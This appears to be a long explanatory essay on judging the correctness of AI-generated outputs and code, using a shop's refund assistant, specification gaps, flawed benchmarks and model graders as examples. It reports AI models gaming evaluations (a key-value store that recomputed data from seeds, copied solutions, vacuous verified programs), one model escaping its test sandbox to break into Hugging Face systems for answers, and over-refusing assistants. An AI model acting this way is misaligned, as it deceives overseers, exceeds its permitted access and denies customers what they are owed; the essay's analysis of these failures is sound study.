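If the inputs are related in one way, the outputs must be related in another. For example, if x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁, the two answers should be the same. When Cho and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether one sentence followed from another, its answer was that the question was open. After they paraphrased the input, its answer was that the sentence did follow. They could tell that at least one answer was wrong without supplying the right one.

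The shop could rewrite an email in broken English and see whether the decision changes. It could also move the delivery date a week later, which should never turn a refund into a refusal, since less time would have passed since delivery. Because the assistant can answer the same email differently on two runs, the shop should compare several runs of each version. It could also run these checks on live emails and pass any disagreement to an employee, though this would mean running the model several times per email.

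Many alarms would be false. Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 tests on three models that are now old, using 36 relations from a catalogue of 191, and found an average failure rate of 18%. They then examined 937 of the failures by hand. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) reports that only about 62% of these were real faults. The rest were false alarms, for instance because the paraphrase had changed the meaning or because both answers were acceptable. Newer models probably fail less often, but these ambiguities come from language itself, so a better model won't remove them.

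### What gets through

Suppose the refund assistant makes the wrong decision on 5% of emails. The shop's checks together stop 80% of the wrong decisions, but they also stop 2% of the good ones. For 10,000 emails, the result is:

| | Released | Held back | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Good decisions | 9,310 | 190 | 9,500 |
| All decisions | 9,410 | 590 | 10,000 |

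The checks hold back 5.9% of cases, and about 1.1% of the released decisions are wrong. In general, if the model's error rate is e, and the checks stop a share d of wrong outputs and a share f of good ones, then

held back = e·d + (1 − e)·f

wrong among released = e·(1 − d) / (1 − held back)

The shop has cut its error rate to almost a fifth without changing the model. At two minutes per email, an employee can deal with the 590 held cases in about 20 hours. This costs £295, compared with £5,000 for checking every email.

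If the model improves, employees will spend a larger share of this work on false alarms. With an error rate of 0.5%, the same checks would hold back 239 emails, and the decisions in 199 of them would be good. An employee who finds nothing wrong in five out of six emails may start approving them without looking.

The shop could save that work by having the assistant try again whenever a check stops it. Rinard notes in a keynote that developers can sample a model repeatedly until an output has the property they want. With an imperfect check, this works badly on an email the model consistently misreads. Suppose the model gets such an email wrong 95% of the time, with each attempt independent. If the shop hands the case to an employee the first time the check stops the assistant, the chance of releasing a wrong decision is 19%. If the assistant keeps trying until something passes, the chance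 is about 80%. Mandl and colleagues sensibly recommend letting the model stop and ask for a review, because forcing it to produce a result encourages it to guess.

### A wrong refusal breaks no limit

The 80% figure also doesn't show which errors the checks miss. A wrong refusal pays out no money, so checks for payments above the purchase price or to a stranger can't catch it. In the worst case for honest customers, all 100 wrong decisions that get through are refusals.

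The main objection to defining correctness by limits is that an assistant that refuses everyone stays within all the limits described so far, and even passes the paraphrase test. Rinard recognised this problem in the printer example, where a program could "trivially satisfy" the rule by always returning 0. A suitably designed test can expose this problem. *PolicyGuard* (2026) uses an airline benchmark in which the agent should refuse in 24 tasks and act in the other 26, so an agent that always refused would fail more than half.

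Refusing a refund that the shop owes has an effect, because it leaves the customer without their money. Many safety systems nonetheless treat doing nothing as the safe choice, which often makes sense for a bank transfer.

Defenders of enforced limits can reply that a shop may narrow them, including limits on refusals, wherever the effects are serious. For example, it could block any refusal when its records show that the customer returned the goods unused within 30 days. This works for that rule, but the check then contains the whole rule, so ordinary code could make the decision without a model. Mandl and colleagues themselves advise using a model only where fixed rules are not enough.

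No such rule can settle whether a blender that "sort of stopped" is faulty. For claims like this, the shop can narrow the limits only by having an employee review the assistant's refusals. If the assistant rejects 1,200 claims of faulty goods a month, reviewing them takes 40 hours and costs £600. If the review finds 100 wrong refusals worth £40 each, customers get back £4,000. The shop pays for both the review and the refunds, so it has little financial reason to set this limit.

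### The price of narrow limits

Tighter limits can also stop a system from doing its job. In the customer-service tests by Sankar and colleagues, agents completed 72.7% of tasks with no checks and 68.9% when the software blocked forbidden actions. They completed 70.9% when blocking came with feedback on which rule the agent had broken and how to fix the problem. The loss was much greater in a separate set of tests where agents were allowed to read records but not change anything. The success rate of direct attempts to make them misbehave fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the agents' success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

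Badly written limits cause some of this problem. When Yu and colleagues had a language model extract rules from written customer-service policies, "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool, including the ones needed to look up and authenticate the user, so no conversation could get past it. Another rule, from an earlier version, blocked 95.9% of the calls it covered in runs where the agent had done its task correctly. Yu and colleagues caught that rule by replaying the rules over records of past conversations. Before switching on a new limit, the refund shop could likewise test it on last month's emails and count how many good decisions it would have stopped.

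Well-drawn limits can constrain an agent without making it much less useful. In the airline tasks, the finished rules reduced violations and made the agent's success more consistent. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) also reports better compliance with no loss of task success.

Even a sound rule can block actions the user wants. In a banking test, Yu and colleagues let the agent pay only accounts that the user had named or had paid before. The rule stopped every payment to an attacker who had planted an account number in a document. It also stopped the agent from paying a bill at a user's request, because the account number appeared only in the bill. The rule treated real and planted bills alike, so someone would have to check the bill and approve the payment.

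## Can people write down everything they want?

People who want proof and people who want fitness for purpose disagree partly about whether a specification can include everything people want. If a shop could write down everything it wants from its refund software, a proof that the software meets that specification would show that it is correct. But if the shop leaves something out, the software can meet the specification and still treat customers badly.

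### The Moon and the missile warning

On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people assessing the threat doubted the report, partly because the system was new and the Soviet leader was in New York. The station's radar had picked up reflections from the rising Moon.

In *The Limits of Correctness*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) saw no reason to think a proof would have prevented the false alarm. Designers start from a model, a simplified description that leaves out most of the world, and write both the program and the specification in terms of it. A proof compares the program with the specification, but nobody has a theory for comparing the model with the world. The designers at Thule had not thought of the Moon, so a formal specification would have omitted it too. Smith thought that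 calling what such proofs establish "correctness" was "somewhere between misleading and immoral", and preferred the term "relative consistency".

One of Smith's examples is a program that splits a number C into two factors, A and B. The programmer specifies that A × B = C and proves that the program meets this specification. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14 instead of 2 and 7. If the programmer rules out 1, the program can return −1 and −14.

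That example shows only that specifications are easy to get wrong. Requiring A and B to be whole numbers greater than 1 solves the problem, provided C isn't prime. Smith's refrigerator is harder to specify. A buyer could write a contract specifying its temperature, power use, volume and cost, but would never think to add that it mustn't fling things at whoever opens the door. The contract could also rule out a good refrigerator if a customer put a running toaster inside and complained about the temperature.

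Smith's objection to proof would hold even for a perfect machine, unlike Fetzer's later objection that physical machines can misbehave. But Smith thought such proofs were useful, because trying to construct one forces programmers to state their model explicitly, and they often find mistakes while doing so.

### Three gaps

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, apply a similar argument to software written by AI agents. They use six letters, which the refund shop can illustrate:

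| Letter | Meaning | In the refund shop |
|---|---|---|
| I | Intent: what the responsible people want | Customers who are owed money get it |
| R | Requirements: what someone has written down | The policy, including its 30-day limit |
| W | The real world | Customers, couriers, neighbours |
| M | The environment model: what the developers assume about W | Delivery dates in the order record are right |
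| P | The implementation | The refund program |
| E | The evaluator that accepts or rejects P | A test suite, a reviewer or a proof checker |

R can be anything from a product document to a formal specification. M does the work of Jackson's environment assertions, and E here means the evaluator. An agent revises P until

E(P, R, M) = pass

While it does so, R, M and E stay fixed.

The requirement gap is the difference between I and R. For example, the shop's policy has no rule for a customer who returns a coat on day 32 after a week in hospital, so a program that follows the policy may refuse a refund the owner would have wanted to give. The model gap is the difference between M and W. It appears, for example, when a courier marks a parcel as delivered but leaves it with a neighbour.

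Unlike the requirement and model gaps, the evaluation gap lies inside the loop. It arises when E accepts a program that breaks R under conditions M includes. For example, the refund program might miscount the days across 29 February, and the tests might not include that date. A sound proof closes this gap because it covers every case M allows, but it can't close the other two. Either of those can lead to a false acceptance, in which E passes a program that would violate I under some real condition.

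A model gap can cause serious harm. In July 2026, evaluators were giving an OpenAI model a cybersecurity test in an environment they assumed was isolated. According to Krentsel and colleagues, the model exploited a flaw in that environment to reach the internet, then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test's answers.

### The database that stopped storing data

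Their main example comes from an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers. In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write key-value stores, which are simple databases that save a value under a key and return it on request. After about 12 rounds without progress, one store suddenly became about six times faster. A surprised reviewer read the code and found a random number generator in the part that reads data.

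The benchmark calculated each test value from the key and a small seed. The agent noticed this, so its program kept only a 16-byte seed for each key and recalculated the value whenever the benchmark read that key. Every value was right, so the program passed the correctness tests, but it no longer stored the data its users gave it.

Krentsel and colleagues find two gaps here. There was no requirement that the store keep whatever values its clients supply, and the benchmark, unlike real clients, used predictable values. They argue that better test values would not have added the missing requirement.

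It is doubtful that a requirement was missing. Liu and colleagues say their correctness check requires a read to return the last value written, and their sample requirements include the same rule. If clients may write any value, a program can obey that rule only by keeping the values in some form. So the requirement to store data was already there, and the fault lay in the test values. The fix they recommend also fits this reading. They would add randomness that the agent can't see, and test the store under memory pressure and after a restart.

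A different failure in the same project is a clearer case of a requirement gap. Liu and colleagues gave an agent a memory budget of 8 GB. The agent's first workable program used all 8 GB while idle and ran out of memory within the first 30 seconds of the test. Nobody had written that a database should leave some memory free, because any experienced engineer would assume it. When Liu and colleagues added a field for headroom, the same agent left about 15% free.

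Whether a shortcut counts as cheating can depend on what someone has written down. Another agent made its store faster by using each key directly as a position in memory, which worked because the keys in the test were closely packed whole numbers. With most other keys, the store would have returned wrong answers. Liu and colleagues treat this as a hack, but note that it would be a legitimate optimisation if the specification guaranteed keys of that kind.

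### Can anyone certify that nothing is missing?

Krentsel and colleagues argue that, in an open and changing world, nobody can generally certify that the requirement gap or the model gap is closed.

To close the requirement gap, someone would have to show that R permits exactly the behaviour that the responsible people would accept in every possible situation. There are far too many situations to record a judgment about each one. People also often can't state the rules they apply, as Shaw's work on tacit knowledge suggests, and they change their minds when they meet a case they hadn't considered. A shop owner may not realise that large refunds need approval until an agent pays its first four-figure one. A program that predicts people's judgments wouldn't solve the problem either, because two such programs can agree on every past case and disagree on the next.

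For the model gap, nobody can show by reasoning from M that M includes everything important. If developers add detail, they have to ask the same question about the larger model. They could test the program in the real world instead, but only under conditions that happen to occur, and they can't cause a major outage just to see how it responds. The world also keeps changing, sometimes because of the software.

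Krentsel and colleagues allow exceptions where both the intent and the relevant world are bounded. Suppose people want an 8-bit adder only to output (x + y) mod 256 for any two 8-bit numbers x and y. There are 65,536 pairs of inputs, and R can state the rule exactly. This closes both gaps for that property, though not for the circuit's speed or power consumption.

The argument is sound, but it proves less than it seems to because it is partly true by definition. Krentsel and colleagues define intent as something with no authoritative written form. Anything a person writes down belongs to R, so no document, however good, could be known to match I completely. The adder is an exception only because they assume that people want a single thing from it.

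Certification is also a very high standard. Nobody can certify that an engineer's model of a bridge includes every condition that matters, yet people reasonably drive across the bridge. Even if nobody can certify that a gap is closed, the gap may be tiny, and the argument doesn't show how large it is.

The same argument applies to other accounts of correctness. If the shop measures its assistant's failure rate on real emails, its staff still judge the replies by criteria that someone wrote down or has in mind, and next month's emails may differ from this month's. So the argument rules out treating a proof as the whole case for a system, but does not by itself favour fitness for purpose over proof.

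Even mathematics, which has no outside world to model, has a version of the requirement gap. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, reports that researchers compared OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion, with the version checked in Lean. In one place the Lean version needed a stronger assumption, so it proved a weaker result. The researchers concluded that Lean had checked something different from the written proof, not that the written proof was wrong.

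### Criteria that change as people look

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) provides direct evidence that people work out what they want by looking at results. Shankar and colleagues asked nine practitioners who had built products on language models to write automatic checks for output from GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model had picked out well-known people and things from 100 tweets and written a sentence about each. Participants had up to 40 minutes with a tool that suggested criteria and turned them into checks, and they marked outputs as good or bad as they worked.

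The participants' criteria changed as they marked more outputs. They added new criteria and reinterpreted old ones, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Several wanted to go back and change earlier marks. One participant who had marked outputs before choosing any criteria discovered rules that weren't in the instructions to the model. Another, who had chosen criteria first, regretted it and recommended that everyone look at 20 examples before starting.

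Nine volunteers recruited on Twitter can't show how common this drift is, and the model is long out of date. But the drift came from the people, so a better model wouldn't necessarily remove it. The same thing happened two years later, when Liu and colleagues had to rewrite the memory budget in a much more technical task, where one might have expected clear requirements from the start.

Drift also makes measurements harder to compare. Suppose the shop's staff are judging 500 replies, and after 250 they decide that every refusal must tell the customer how to appeal. Some replies they already passed would now fail. They need to judge the first 250 again, or the failure rate will mix two standards. A specification written before anyone had seen a reply would probably have left out the rule about appeals.

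### Revising requirements after release

Since people discover requirements by using software, Krentsel and colleagues propose to keep revising R after release. They call this process the assurance–revision loop, and it encloses the loop in which an agent writes and tests code. When the released software does something people reject, the team saves enough evidence to reproduce the problem, then works out whether the fault is in the program, the requirements, the environment model, the evaluator or a safeguard, and repairs that part. The agent writes and tests the program again, and the team releases it gradually, with limits on how many users it can affect and a tested way to undo the change.

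For the key-value store, the team would write down that the store must preserve any value a client supplies. It would also replace the predictable test values and add a monitor that compares what clients read with what they wrote, then try the new version on a small group of users. The refund shop might first run a new version on copies of real emails without sending replies, then use it for 1% of customers, then for the rest.

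Agents can do much of this work, such as sorting through logs and looking for cases that the requirements don't cover. But Krentsel and colleagues argue that people with authority over the intent must decide what the software should do. Adding more AI reviewers won't help if they all rely on the same incomplete requirements. As code becomes easier to produce, Krentsel and colleagues expect human judgment and realistic testing to be among the main bottlenecks.

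They have not tested the whole loop. Its parts, such as gradual release and reviews after failures, are standard practice. Liu and colleagues tried something similar during development, using an auditing agent that periodically read the code for signs of cheating and added tests when it found any. The resulting databases passed all their tests and beat the best existing system in all 18 configurations, by up to 4.6 times. So the result can be useful even if the requirements are incomplete at the start, though nobody knows how much cheating the auditor missed.

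The loop depends on someone noticing a failure. If the refund assistant wrongly refuses people who then give up, the shop doesn't learn that anything needs revising. People must also be able to tolerate the failures. Smith made this point about the missile defence system that the United States was planning in 1985, which would have needed at least ten million lines of code. Programs usually earn trust by working in their real setting for a long time, but nobody could test that system in its real setting without a nuclear war.

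### Asking a model to write the specification

If writing specifications takes this much work, people may prefer to have a language model do it. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts needed several person-weeks to write formal specifications for HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Models then wrote their own specifications from each problem's description and a working program. A specification counted as good if a model could prove that it accepted every right answer in a large test set and couldn't prove that it accepted any of ten wrong answers.

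The best model, from late 2025, managed this for only 28% of the problems. The difficulty of the proofs explains much of that low score. When the same model tried to prove that the experts' own specifications accepted all the right answers, it succeeded for only 30%, so the 28% score is weak evidence that the model's specifications were worse than the experts'.

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) examined what a verifier has verified when it accepts a program. They reproduced an existing method in which a model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and had Claude Opus 4.7 make ten attempts at each HumanEval problem. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 programs, but only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a separately defined specification. On two harder sets of problems, the share was 2.7% and 2.3%.

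The 1.9% figure needs careful interpretation, as Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge, because a program can state a meaningful postcondition without referring to a separate specification, and a separate specification can be trivial. It is more telling that 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition at all. Dafny had checked such things as whether they would finish, but not whether they gave the right answer. The examples in the method's prompt had no postconditions either, and the model probably copied that pattern. The programs were mostly good, since 92.6% of all attempts passed HumanEval's basic tests, but Dafny's verification provided almost no evidence of that.

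Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own stricter method, which rejects any component whose postcondition doesn't refer to the separate specification. It produced 1,080 fully verified programs for one set of problems in the language Rust and 1,545 for another. In the first group, 11.5% of the programs failed tests that the model had not seen, as did 14.8% in the second. Faulty specifications are a likely cause, but errors in the tests or in the translation from Dafny to Rust could explain some of the failures.

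Of the 1,316 programs in the second group that were verified and passed the hidden tests, only 41% also passed checks of the specification itself. One of these checks ran the postcondition on wrong answers to see whether it rejected them. In an example from the paper, a program should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the result not be negative. Given 5, 3 and 7, the program returns 0 and still passes verification.

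A model can also copy a program's mistakes into the specification. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models 1,403 small C programs from programming contests, including 903 wrong ones. Each model wrote a formal specification from the problem and the program, without being told whether the program was right. A faithful specification should make a wrong program fail verification.

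For each model, only about a quarter of the wrong programs got a specification that was both valid and faithful. Across the three models, 185 specifications let a wrong program pass, about 7% of all attempts on wrong programs. Of these, 111 repeated the program's error and 74 were too weak to expose it. Most failures were the opposite, with even correct programs passing only 18% of the time. Wang and colleagues turned off the models' extended reasoning and classified the specifications with an automatic method that agreed only moderately with human judges, so the exact figures may not carry over to current practice.

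One of their examples illustrates Smith's "relative consistency". The problem defines a growing diamond of cells step by step, and a correct program calculates the number of cells as 2n(n − 1) + 1. Given only the program, the model wrote a specification requiring the result to equal that formula, and the verifier accepted it at once. Given the problem as well, the model specified the step-by-step definition, which was closer to what the problem required, but the verifier couldn't complete the proof. Someone who looked only at the share of verified programs would prefer the specification that repeats the code.

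Models can also make specifications too strict. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge whether programs were correct and, separately, to write tests for the same problems. Four Qwen2.5 models of different sizes judged fairly well, scoring 0.74 to 0.90 on a scale where 1 means no mistakes. But their tests accepted only 19–42% of the correct programs, often because the models had invented requirements or worked out the wrong expected answer.

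The same models did much better when they could answer with a short rule. They left out many words when asked to list every word in a given list that met a condition, such as containing a double letter, but three of them scored 0.98 or higher when asked to write the condition as a line or two of code. Letting newer models reason before answering nearly closed the gap on the word lists, but gave mixed results for tests of programs. Claude Opus 4.8's tests accepted 79% of correct programs instead of 49%, while GPT-5.1's tests did not improve.

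These results suggest that a model could reliably turn the refund shop's 30-day limit into code, but somebody should check any list of acceptable excuses it writes. That person should also look for missing excuses, because when Chen and colleagues planted errors in lists of acceptable answers, models reviewing the lists caught wrong entries far more often than missing ones.

### Writing down only what matters

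Defenders of formal methods can accept all this and still specify the few properties that matter most. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on AI-written code, concedes that a full specification of a messy real-world application is often longer and harder to write than the application. Even so, it recommends precise types, targeted proofs and property-based tests, which check a general rule on thousands of random inputs.

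In the essay's example, a test generates random lists, sorts them and checks that no item is smaller than the one before it. The test takes a few lines and would catch many bugs, but a function that always returned an empty list would pass. A second rule, that the result must contain exactly the same items as the original, excludes that function and completes the specification of sorting.

One such rule would have been enough for the key-value store. Tests that wrote random values, read them back and compared the two would have exposed the agent's trick, even if nobody had anticipated it. The lean-zip theorem is another useful partial specification.

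The shop's cap on refunds is another such rule. If the assistant tries to refund £4,000 for a £40 blender, the cap limits the shop's loss to £40, even if the shop has failed to write down other things it wants. Smith's objection has little force against this kind of rule, as long as the order record has the right price.

A partial specification is less safe as a target. A human programmer told only about the cap on refunds would still try to write a sensible refund program, because they know what refunds are for. An agent that tries thousands of versions and keeps the cheapest one that never exceeds the cap could end up with one that refuses every refund.

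## Can tests and graders stand in for the requirement?

The refund shop's written rules cover only part of what it wants from its assistant. For the rest, the shop needs an oracle. An oracle is anything used to judge whether an output is right, such as a reference answer, a test, an employee or another model. When people call a generative component "95% correct", they usually mean that some oracle accepted 95% of its outputs. The oracle can err by accepting an output that people wouldn't want (a false acceptance) or by rejecting a good one.

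### The oracle problem

In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker questioned the assumption behind most software testing that testers can tell whether an output is right. "On Testing Non-testable Programs" calls a program non-testable if there is no oracle, meaning a way to check its output, or if using one would take an impractical amount of effort. Lecture slides from COINSE, a software engineering group at the South Korean university KAIST, list three ways this happens: the program is meant to find an answer that nobody knows, it produces too much output for anyone to check, or the testers misunderstand what it should do and so misjudge its output.

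The refund shop has at least the last two problems. The staff can't read all 10,000 replies a month, and an employee who thinks the 30-day limit runs from the date of the order would mark good decisions as wrong.

Weyuker also noted that testers can often recognise a wrong answer without knowing the right one. DevelopSense, a software testing consultancy, illustrates this with the cosine function, which always lies between −1 and 1. A program that returns 4.2 is wrong whatever the angle. Metamorphic relations, such as the paraphrase test, build on the same idea.

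### Wrong answer keys

Benchmark designers usually get around the oracle problem by writing down the right answers in advance. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) checked those answers for τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and corrected 24 of its 50 airline tasks.

In one of these tasks, a customer complains about a delayed flight but doesn't want to change or cancel it. The airline's policy allows no compensation in that case, but the answer key includes a $150 certificate, so an agent would have to break the policy to pass. In another task, the key includes a charge for two bags that should have been free. Cuadron and colleagues also found that 31 of the 50 instructions were too vague. For instance, a customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" while having two on file, when only one of them would be accepted as correct.

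Not all 24 corrections matter equally. One just removes some unnecessary flight searches and a calculation from the reference steps. τ-bench compares the final state of the airline's records, which a search doesn't change, so that correction probably changes no grades. But the revised benchmark ranked three models differently:

| Model | Original airline tasks | Revised airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
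| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

GPT-5 went from last on the original scores to first on the revised ones. Some of the change comes from clearer instructions rather than corrected answers, but anyone who had chosen a model by the original scores might have chosen the wrong one. Wrong answer keys also make an agent that is confident and right look overconfident, which is one reason Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26 tasks.

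Experts make mistakes in answer keys too. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists for *TheoPhysEval*. They asked for numerical answers because a formula can take many equivalent forms, and using a model to compare formulas would add errors. They first marked GPT-6 Astra wrong on several problems, then consulted the physicists who had contributed them. All but one of the apparent failures were due to subtle errors in the human solutions, and correcting these brought Astra's score to 49 out of 50.

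Rechecking only the answers on which the physicist and the model disagreed can't reveal a mistake they both made. Two independent derivations are unlikely to produce the same wrong decimal number, but some of the physicists had used AI tools to solve their problems, so the derivations weren't always independent.

### Tests that check the wrong things

Coding benchmarks usually rely on tests, so that any program that behaves properly can pass. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The model reads a problem description and changes the project's code, which must then pass tests that the model hasn't seen. In 2024, three engineers reviewed each problem to remove unfair ones.

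Tests can reject correct solutions. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests accepted only one particular implementation. One problem was to make a diagram tool show Python's type hints. Its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, but that name wasn't in the description, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description left out. One description covered a single bug, while the tests covered three.

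The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could solve those without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%.

Some models had information that the problem descriptions left out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had picked up the parameter in training, from a later version of the software. So a model could fail because the tests were flawed, or pass because it had seen the answer in training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a harder one, SWE-Bench Pro.

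OpenAI withdrew that recommendation too after the audit in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and the group judged 249 broken, or 34% of the benchmark. A parallel review by AI agents and a researcher found 200, and OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

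The best score on SWE-Bench Pro was 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests and cheating could each explain some of those passes. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories.

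Flaws in tests matter more when agents write the code than when people do, because agents often revise their code until it passes. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Verification*, recommends this way of working but warns that a feature can pass its test and still be broken if the code and the test are based on the same misunderstanding. Osmani prefers end-to-end tests, which use the software as a customer would, and calls them "very hard to trick". That is too optimistic, since the agent whose key-value store kept no data had passed a benchmark that wrote and read values much as a client would.

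An experiment at Google gives some idea of how much a test depends on its author's understanding. In *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts*, Tufano, McClure and colleagues (2026) had an agent describe what a piece of code should do and then write tests for it. They tried the tests on 90 past bugs from the company. The tests caught 54.9% of the bugs when the agent's description covered the behaviour that the bug had violated, but only 19.4% when it didn't.

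### Would the maintainers accept it?

Even good tests check only what code does, but maintainers also have to read, extend and repair the code. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers weren't told who had written each change.

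Project maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other code or didn't fix the problem.

The adjustment was necessary because maintainers are fallible too. When METR gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, they approved only 68%. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old, and the models had one attempt with no feedback, so current agents may do much better. The study is stronger evidence that tests and maintainers apply different standards than of how large the gap is today.

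METR also checked whether the tests had rejected correct fixes. Maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a wrongly rejected fix for only one problem. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, which chose problems that a strong model kept failing and asked whether the tests could reject a correct solution. METR asked whether they had actually done so, and its sample of 27 problems is small.

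Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, has tried to build the maintainers' standard into a benchmark. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark is meant to measure whether the maintainer would merge the change, meaning add it to the project. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* reports that the grading combines hidden tests with a maintainer's rubric, whose criteria cover style and project conventions as well as behaviour.

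For Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026), more than 20 open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each task. A change that fails any of their blocking criteria scores zero. Any other change scores the weighted total of the rubric items it satisfies. Some criteria test for thoroughness. If a request mentions a bug in one place and similar code nearby has the same bug, the agent should fix both, because a maintainer would expect that without having to ask.

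Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for its newer Claude Fable 5.2. These figures are not the percentage of changes that a maintainer would merge. An agent would score 45% if half its changes met every blocking criterion and those changes averaged 90% on the rubric. Another agent would get the same score if all its changes met the blocking criteria but averaged 45%. Half of the first agent's changes would be nearly ready to merge, but a maintainer might not want any of the second agent's.

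A rubric is also only a written prediction of what the maintainer would decide. Grading with a rubric is more consistent than METR's reviewers were, but the rubric can leave out things the maintainer would notice in a particular change. A maintainer's approval doesn't prove that code is good, either. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project originally accepted, and Cognition's audits often found subtle faults in the original changes, including a security vulnerability in one of them.

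### Models as graders

The shop might use a second language model to grade the assistant's replies. If employees have already decided how an email should be handled, the grading model can compare the assistant's reply with that reference answer. It can recognise that "we'll return your forty pounds" and "refund: £40" mean the same thing, which a simple text comparison can't. But it will repeat any mistake in the reference.

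Tone and clarity have no single reference answer, so the shop could give the grader a rubric instead. The grader might then check whether the reply gives the true reason for a refusal and tells the customer how to appeal. In pairwise comparison, another method, the grader sees two replies and picks the better one. This is useful when people find it easier to compare replies than to say what makes one good, but it doesn't establish that the better reply is good enough.

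Winning most pairwise comparisons doesn't show that an improvement is large. In the Google experiment, a larger model acted as the grader and rated the new method's tests better than an ordinary agent's in 77.8% of cases. With five runs, the new method found 63.2% of the bugs, 9.8 percentage points more than the ordinary agent. The grader also rated the new tests better than those written by human developers in 51 of 90 cases (56.7%). That is close enough to half to be luck, and Tufano and colleagues reasonably treat it as parity.

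The audit of SWE-Bench Pro offers some evidence of how well model graders agree with people. The engineers' judgments overlapped with the AI review's in 74% of the cases where the AI review had assigned a type of flaw to a task. This figure is an imperfect measure of a model's judgment, because a researcher made the final decision in the AI review, and both groups looked only at tasks that the filter had already flagged. The AI review also noticed weak tests less often, in 4.1% of the benchmark compared with the engineers' 9.4%. A grader that misses weak tests will tend to let false acceptances through.

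A grader can also be useless despite high agreement with employees. If 99% of the assistant's decisions are right, a grader that approves everything agrees with careful employees 99% of the time without catching any mistakes. The shop needs to measure separately how often the grader rejects good replies and how often it approves bad ones.

Model graders also have well-known biases towards the reply they see first, longer replies, and writing that resembles their own. The shop can deal with the order bias by showing the grader each pair of replies in both orders and counting only consistent verdicts. The bias towards similar writing is harder to remove, and a grader from the same model family as the assistant may also misread the refund policy in the same way.

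### How grader errors distort a success rate

Suppose the assistant handles 1,000 emails and gets 900 right. The grader wrongly fails 5% of the good outputs and wrongly passes 20% of the bad ones. It passes 855 good outputs and 20 bad ones, so the measured success rate is 87.5%, but the true rate is 90%.

In general, if the true success rate is s, and the grader fails a share a of good outputs and passes a share b of bad ones, then

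reported rate = s(1 − a) + (1 − s)b

With the same grader, other assistants would get these results:

| True success rate | Reported success rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 57.5% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 87.5% |
| 99% | 94.25% |

The grader overstates the success rate of a poor assistant and understates that of a good one. The two kinds of error cancel out when the true success rate is 80%. For an assistant that fails on only 1% of emails, the grader reports failures on 5.75%, and most of those are false alarms.

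If the shop knows a and b, it can work backwards:

s = (reported rate − b) / (1 − a − b)

A reported rate of 94.25% then gives the true 99%. But the result is very sensitive to a. If the shop believes the grader fails 4% of good outputs when it actually fails 5%, the formula gives 97.7%. The shop would then think its assistant makes more than twice as many mistakes as it does.

Employees could instead recheck only the decisions the grader fails. In a sample of 500 emails with five bad decisions, the grader would fail four of the bad decisions and about 25 good ones. Rechecking these 29 takes an hour, compared with 17 hours for the whole sample. But to learn how many mistakes the grader misses, employees also have to read replies that it passed. Bad decisions are so rare that the shop would need about 5,000 emails to collect 50 of them.

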